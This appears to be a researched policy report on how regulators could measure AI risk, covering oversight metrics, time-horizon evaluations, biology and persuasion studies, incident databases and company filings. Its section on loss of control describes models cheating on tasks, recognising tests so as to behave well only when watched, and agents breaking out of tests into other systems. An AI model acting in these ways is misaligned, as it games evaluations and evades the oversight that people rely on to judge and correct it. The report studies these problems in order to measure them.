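Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes two further measures that other companies could copy, one of how well people oversee AI agents and one of how a company divides its computing power. In August, Anthropic's automatic monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. In one week of July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work.

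Like the count of banned accounts, the rate of blocked decisions depends partly on how strict the monitoring is. The computing figure is closer to a direct measurement, but the company still has to decide which projects count as safety work. Anthropic also says that some safety research needs researchers more than computing power.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a longer list, covering models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They count a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for sensitive work such as AI research or making training data, even if the public can use it too. Most of the items call for descriptions, but a few could become figures:

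- the share of the company's internal computing for running models that goes to these models, averaged over a month
- how long the models usually work without human steering
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews

The last of these is the most useful, because it would fall if people stopped checking what AI does to its successors. But it wouldn't distinguish a careful review from a glance, so Charnock and colleagues also ask what methods the reviewers use. They suggest updating benchmark scores after every major internal release or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

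They acknowledge that disclosing a large shift of computing power towards internal research could push competitors to make the same shift. They therefore propose publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outsiders. Such secrecy can keep the most useful evidence from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. There is less reason to withhold the speed-up itself, as with other periodic totals, and Anthropic let METR publish it.

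Developers could include such figures in the summaries of internal risk that California already requires. Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* proposes one reporting standard for California, New York and the European Union.

### Loss of human control

Nobody has recorded a lasting loss of control over an AI system. AI agents have broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems, but people stopped them. A quarterly count of lasting losses of control would stay at zero until one happened, and the report would then come too late to be of much use. Regulators therefore rely on evaluations, which test whether a model could escape control and whether its behaviour suggests that it might.

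METR's time horizon, a common test, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete on its own. Understanding AI explains that METR hired programmers and recorded how long they took on each task. METR then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person ten hours. Long horizons matter for control because an agent that can work alone for longer can do more before anyone checks on it.

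METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. If a model attempted ten 16-hour tasks, completed four honestly, cheated on four and failed two, its success rate under these three methods would be 40%, 67% and 80%, respectively.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Estimated horizon |
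|---|---|---|
| Failure | 4 of 10 = 40% | Below 16 hours |
| Left out | 4 of 6 = 67% | Above 16 hours |
| Success | 8 of 10 = 80% | Further above 16 hours |

The higher estimates are also less reliable, because METR has few tasks long enough to show where the success rate finally drops to half.

Each scoring rule has a use. An employer who wants to delegate work should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about loss of control might reasonably count it as success, because their concern is a model that gets results by ignoring the rules. A regulator would have to set one rule for every company. Otherwise, a developer could choose the rule that gives the lower number, which could be less than a twentieth of what a rival would report for the same model. The regulator should also ask for the share of runs with cheating, which may be a better measure of control than the horizon.

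Some models can also tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Newer models may well do better.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations that it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 96% of tests, they will measure 0.2%. The successor appears five times as safe only because it recognises more tests. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report how well their models recognise tests, which would at least warn readers when a low measured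 rate is unreliable.

### Help with biological weapons

Developers usually measure the danger of biological misuse with exams. Götting and colleagues wrote difficult questions about laboratory problems for the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025). OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields. The result was alarming, but a person who has the right answer may still make mistakes in the laboratory.

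Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the danger more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks that represented the steps of building a virus, with or without help from language models. The share who completed the core tasks was 5.2% with AI help and 6.6% without it.

These percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. A 6-point improvement would nearly double the novices' chance of success, so the trial could not rule out a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 10%, a trial would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as this one had.

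A large trial would be expensive, because every participant needs laboratory space, materials and supervision for weeks. The results would also arrive late. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published theirs in February 2026, after developers had released more capable models, so the finding is weak evidence about the models available now. Even a huge trial could use only harmless substitutes for a weapon, and a result for novices wouldn't apply to trained biologists.

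This is too much to ask of each company every year. Governments could instead make the developers share the cost of one large trial every year or two, using the current leading models. The trial would give a figure for AI in general, without dividing it among companies. For individual models, exams would remain the only practical measure, and a report should present them as tests of knowledge.

### Political influence and concentration of power

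Experiments can measure persuasion quite well. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that argued for a candidate. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that favoured Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him.

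The effect on an election also depends on how many voters talk to chatbots and which parties the chatbots favor. Suppose ten million people vote, and 200,000 of them have talked to a chatbot that pressed them to support party A. If 3% of those 200,000 switched their vote to party A, it gained 6,000 votes. If other chatbots won 4,000 votes for party B, the net effect was 2,000 votes, or 0.02% of the total. No one could detect an effect that small from the election result, and the experiment alone can't show how many people had such conversations, how long the effect lasted or whether it changed anyone's vote.

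A developer could use its logs to estimate how many conversations are political, but it would then have to separate persuasion from information. That is difficult because a voter who asks for the case against a tax may only want to know the arguments. A rule that required developers to classify conversations this way might also raise First Amendment problems, as California's social media law did. Requiring a developer to count the covert influence campaigns it has shut down would carry less legal risk, but the count would again cover only the campaigns it detected. Nobody has proposed a convincing unit for slower effects, such as lower trust in courts or newspapers.

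Concentration of power is even harder to quantify, because the term covers several fears and no single figure could measure them all. People fear that a few companies will control an important market, that governments will come to depend on those companies, and that a small group of insiders will use a model far more capable than anything their opponents have.

Market share can at least be measured. Competition authorities often measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. In a hypothetical market where three chatbot companies have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the score is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Under American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

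The result depends on which products are counted as part of the market. If people use chatbots and search engines for the same purposes, and one search company handles 80% of the combined requests, the chatbot companies' shares fall to 10%, 6% and 4%. The score rises to 6,552, but the leading chatbot company now looks minor. Market share can also fall while a company's power grows. For example, a developer that stopped selling its best model and kept it for its own researchers would lose customers but might gain a decisive lead.

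Charnock and colleagues mention the fear of power concentrating within AI companies, and propose that developers disclose roughly how many employees can use internal models and how senior they are. A company could easily report this. The number would still need interpretation, because restricting access protects a model from theft but also means fewer people can use it.

### Whether to require weak proxies now

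The best argument for requiring imperfect figures now is that developers cannot collect baseline data later. Anthropic could compare August with February because it had records from both months, and a company that discards its records cannot make that kind of comparison. A legal duty would also help with developers' reluctance to disclose before their rivals do, which Sarma and colleagues call a collective action problem. They also say that several imperfect signals are worth more than any single definitive metric, and that annual assessments may be too slow.

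A serious argument for waiting is that companies will optimise whatever number the law uses. Suppose a regulator allowed AI to lead no more than half of a developer's research. The developer could split a long task into ten short ones and have an employee click "approve" between them. This would move the work from level 4 to level 3, although the clicking would be the only change. Benchmarks have the same weakness. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of their release, and that optimisation makes the benchmarks less informative before then.

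Companies may also have reasons both to overstate and to understate the same figure. A high automation score might impress investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out. But the same score might also persuade a legislature to intervene, so readers couldn't correct for bias by assuming that companies always understate it.

A bad official figure can do harm in other ways. A low rate of misbehaviour in tests might reassure officials who would otherwise have asked harder questions, and a definition written into a statute may remain in force after the technology it describes is obsolete.

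These objections apply most strongly to limits and penalties based on a weak measure. They apply less to a duty to report that measure, provided that the developer also supplies the underlying records and the duty expires after two years unless the regulator renews it. Under those conditions, figures on research automation and human review are worth requiring now, mostly in confidence. A legislature would have to decide what it was trying to measure before it could require figures on political persuasion or concentration of power.

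Even a legislature that prefers to wait should make developers keep the relevant logs, ratings and test transcripts for several years, so that a measure accepted later could also be applied to data from 2026.

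## What outside evaluators, incident databases and company filings show

Developers would supply most of the figures discussed so far, so a regulator would need a way to check them. Researchers already test models, public databases collect news of AI incidents, and listed companies describe AI risks in their filings to financial regulators. This evidence can expose gaps in a developer's report but can't replace it, because only the developer knows how much people use its models, and it holds most records of what went wrong.

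### Who tests models for social impact

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared 186 reports that developers published when they released a model with 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. They scored the detail in each on seven subjects, from 0 to 3 per subject. On bias, for example, a report gets 0 if it has nothing on the subject, 1 if it has only a statement such as "we check for bias", 2 if it gives a result on a named test, and 3 if it also explains enough for a reader to understand or repeat the test. For environmental and financial costs, a developer could earn 1 by naming the hardware it used.

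The developers' averages below come from adding up the study's quarterly figures, and the outsiders' averages are estimates from its totals. An outside study that tests ten models counts as ten evaluations.

| Subject | Release reports scoring zero | Developers' average at release | Outside evaluations | Outsiders' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.70 | 465 | About 2.9 |
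| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 0.91 | 1,388 | About 2.7 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% | 0.72 | 386 | About 2.9 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 0.66 | 154 | About 2.6 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.28 | 162 | About 2.5 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 0.54 | 164 | About 1.0 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 92% | 0.12 | 0 | None |

Across all subjects, and including reports they published after release, developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. This comparison disadvantages developers because they get a zero for every subject they leave out, while an academic who studies only bias isn't marked down for ignoring water use. Excluding zeros, release reports averaged about 1.7, which roughly halves the gap.

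The scores also measure how well a test was described rather than how good it was. A thorough account of a poor benchmark can earn a 3. Nearly all of these evaluations examine what a model does when a researcher prompts it, so even a perfect set would not show how many people the model had harmed.

### Why developers report less than they used to

Developers' reporting on the environment has become much worse. The average score fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies, so new companies with poor habits can't fully explain the drop. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent one. Across developers, however, the average score for bias recovered to 1.09 in the last quarter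 they studied.

They also interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models. One, at a for-profit company, said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies had stopped reporting on the environment because it had become a touchy subject and they didn't want to look bad. A third blamed the lack of good methods. That is a fair excuse for privacy and labour but a poor one for energy, which companies reported in more detail three years earlier.

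Outsiders can fill only some of these gaps. Anybody with an account can test a chatbot for stereotypes, but only the developer can say where its training data came from, how much computing power it used, what the model cost, and how many people labelled data or moderated content, in which countries and for what pay. Outsiders made 101 evaluations of sensitive content in Anthropic's models but none of the models' environmental impact, on which the company's own release reports also scored zero. Outside researchers also concentrate on famous models, so a reporting scheme that relied on their work would leave smaller developers largely unexamined.

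The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies on 100 points of disclosure. Its first edition, in 2023, found every company opaque about the effects of its models after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) still lists impact among the subjects companies disclose least about. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost 2 to 6 points. The researchers changed some questions in 2025, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test.

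### How the incident databases gather cases

Incident databases come closer to counting harm, but they depend mostly on journalists. Volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database from news reports. People also choose the cases in AIAAIC, another database, while the OECD's monitor uses software to group news articles. The OECD's monitor was adding about 330 reports a month when the AI Incident Database held 1,140 incidents in total, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

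The same event can produce many articles. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the AI Incident Database contained 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025. Counting reports instead of incidents would give a widely covered case far more weight than an obscure one. Combining databases creates more duplicates to find and merge.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six steps between a harm and a database entry:

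1. Somebody can detect the harm.
2. Somebody recognises that AI was responsible.
3. A record of it survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The case fits the database's definition of an incident.

A sudden, strange injury to an articulate English speaker has a good chance of passing all six. The paper contrasts this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No borrower can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem.

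Harms that build up slowly often go unreported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone would report. Every account in its data came through a journalist, lawyer, regulator or platform rather than directly from a child.

Even when a case reaches a database, its entry may contain little about the cause. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the databases contain only information that was made public or volunteered, so they are better for broad statistics than for explaining incidents. For example, an analyst can classify an incident as fraud without learning what instructions the model received.

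### Why a rising count need not mean rising harm

A harm is counted only if it passes every step, so a change in any one step changes the final count. Suppose AI causes 10,000 harms in a year and half of the cases that reach each step pass it.

| | Harms | Share reported at step 4 | Share passing each other step | Incidents in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 50% | 50% | 156 |
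| Second year | 10,000 | 75% | 50% | 234 |
| Third year | 8,000 | 75% | 50% | 188 |

In the second year, newspapers take more interest in AI, and the count rises by half although harm hasn't changed. By the third year, harm has fallen by a fifth, but the count is still 20% above where it started.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that as AI becomes routine, the press may stop covering individual failures, and the incident count could then fall while harm grew. Increases in the count caused by press attention are a particular problem because that attention tends to grow along with the use of AI. A researcher who found that incidents rose with usage might only have measured an increase in press coverage.

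*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes corrections to incident counts like those used in epidemiology. It divides incidents by a measure of exposure, uses Google search trends to adjust for public attention, and allows for late reports. For example, if databases typically record 60% of a month's incidents by this point, and 30 have appeared so far, the estimate for that month is 50. These adjustments are sensible, but they can't account for kinds of harm that the press never reports.

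A government incident database could depend less on press reports. Bloomberg Government reported in December 2025 that the Future Society, a non-profit, wanted a national database that companies could report to, like those for aviation and medical devices. If companies could choose what to send, it would have the same weakness as drug reporting.

### Matching incidents to company filings

Companies that sell shares in the United States must describe their material risks, including AI risks, every year. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) explains that false or incomplete statements in these filings can lead to action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), private lawsuits or criminal charges, so the filings look like a promising source.

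In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues tested whether the filings mention the harms that AI actually does. They combined the three incident databases and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016. They also collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI involved in at least one incident. A language model assigned each incident one of 24 risk types, such as fraud or loss of privacy, and did the same for passages about AI in the filings. Its labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

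The researchers then checked whether the company had named the incident's risk type before the incident, and whether the company named that risk type in its next regular filing or reported the incident itself. They could make both checks for 1,901 incidents.

| | Disclosed afterwards | Not disclosed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed before the incident** | 845 | 7 |
| **Not disclosed before** | 99 | 950 |

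Companies had therefore never named the relevant risk type for half of the incidents. For example, in November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and neither Alphabet's previous filing nor its next one covered that type of harm. In the same month, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings already covered.

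Filings named the risk types of 67% of system failures, which include errors, breakdowns and security weaknesses. They did so for only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, meaning damage to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. A company that lists many risks is more likely to match an incident by chance, so the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents to estimate how often this would happen. Chance alone would have given 29% of social system harms an earlier warning, but only 1% had one.

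The best explanation is financial materiality. A company can lose customers or face lawsuits when its product malfunctions, but damage to public debate rarely gives any one person grounds to sue. Materiality would also explain why filings missed 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation, where the victims usually bear the loss.

Disclosure has improved overall. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies never named fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For social harms, the share has stayed at 96% even since 2024.

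All of these results make the filings look more informative than they are, because a general warning counts as a match even if it wouldn't help anyone understand the incident. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. When they had already named the risk, they usually left the passage unchanged or edited it without adding anything about the risk.

The gap is larger for frontier AI. More than 6,700 of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that files with the SEC. The filings did not cover Anthropic or OpenAI, which was not listed. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

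### Annual reports and event filings

British annual reports contain even less about actual harm. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to search 9,821 reports by 1,362 listed companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports gave specifics, such as the systems concerned and the money set aside to make them comply with a law. The model flagged possible harm from AI in seven reports, and a manual check confirmed incidents in four.

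Four is not a reliable count of the companies where AI has harmed people, because British law requires the annual report to describe a company's principal risks, and that duty doesn't include counting AI incidents. Jaworski and Sutton also acknowledge that vague wording may reflect immature management or fear of lawsuits, and their data can't distinguish between the two.

A wider search gives broadly similar results. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, read annual reports, ethics principles and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues goals its makers didn't intend.

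American companies must also report certain important events within days, on Form 8-K. In the study by Allmendinger and colleagues, companies reported 33 incidents themselves, 27 of them in these filings or the equivalent for foreign companies. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Chincholikar and Chawla, who looked for AI incidents in later US filings and found that 1.3% were specifically disclosed.

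*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K, modelled on the SEC's 2023 rule for cyberattacks. This would produce faster reports of serious failures, but companies would only have to report what matters to investors, so they could lawfully leave out most fraud and nearly all social harm. The paper also proposes reversing changes made in 2012 that let large private firms avoid public reporting, which could bring in unlisted frontier developers.

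A legislature could instead require companies to include a fixed figure in the filing, whether or not it affects profits. American mine operators have to include their safety records in financial filings, and *Whose Risks Count?* cites research showing that injuries fell after this requirement began. Saeri and colleagues cite evidence that British companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once they had to report those emissions. Both requirements covered a defined quantity, which the AI passages in today's filings lack.

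### Using outside lists to find missing cases

Incident databases are poor measures of harm, but they can still test whether a developer's count is complete. Suppose a developer reports 200 incidents in a year and the databases contain 50 that involve its models, 40 of which are also in its report. The developer found 80% of the cases that outsiders found. If it found the same share of all the others, there were 250:

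**Estimated total** = developer's count × outsiders' count ÷ cases on both lists = 200 × 50 ÷ 40 = 250

Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. That assumption fails here because a famous case will reach both the newspapers and the developer, so the true total is probably above 250. A regulator should ask the developer to explain the ten missing cases rather than publish the estimate as a measure of harm. To do that, it needs enough detail on each reported incident to match the lists.

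Outside evaluators could do the remaining checks by recalculating reported totals from raw logs and testing the developer's classifiers on conversations the company hasn't seen. Illinois's compliance auditors could do this work.

### Access and security

The access evaluators need depends on the indicator. An ordinary account may be enough to test for bias or harmful advice, but the company can close it if the tests break its terms of use. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, propose that developers promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith. A law could make the promise binding.

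To check energy use, misuse or incidents, an evaluator needs the company's meters and logs, which researchers cannot get just by asking. Reuel and colleagues suggest public infrastructure through which companies could securely report computing and energy use. This would also make reporting cheaper for small developers. Someone would still have to confirm that the submitted data were correct, which requires a legal right to inspect their source.

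Developers have good reasons to worry about outside audits. Every extra person with access to a model's weights is someone else a thief can bribe or hack, and transcripts of an agent breaking into a server may amount to instructions for doing it. Logs also contain users' private conversations. But very few indicators require access to weights. Auditors can count closed accounts or check electricity bills without it, and they can read sensitive material on the company's premises and take away only the results. Security concerns therefore justify restricting what auditors may copy, but not letting developers check their own figures.

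### Who should pay the evaluators

An evaluator whose next contract depends on the company has a reason to be lenient. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent retests found that 59% did. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then polluted less.

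The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered most. An AI company's logs are also harder to recheck than a chimney's emissions. The experiment is still the best model available. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, much as New York will make large developers share the cost of its new office. The regulator could choose the evaluator and have a second one repeat part of the work.

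Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR's investigators, for example, needed an invitation from OpenAI. Academics also have ties to developers. Some of Reuel's co-authors had worked on models that the study scored, and some organisations that fund Saeri's research group were among the companies it examined. Both teams disclosed these ties, and Saeri's says its funders had no influence over the results. Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, so banning everyone with a past connection might leave no competent evaluators. A more realistic rule could require evaluators to declare their ties, bar them from working for a developer for a year or two after assessing it, and let them publish their conclusions without the company's approval.
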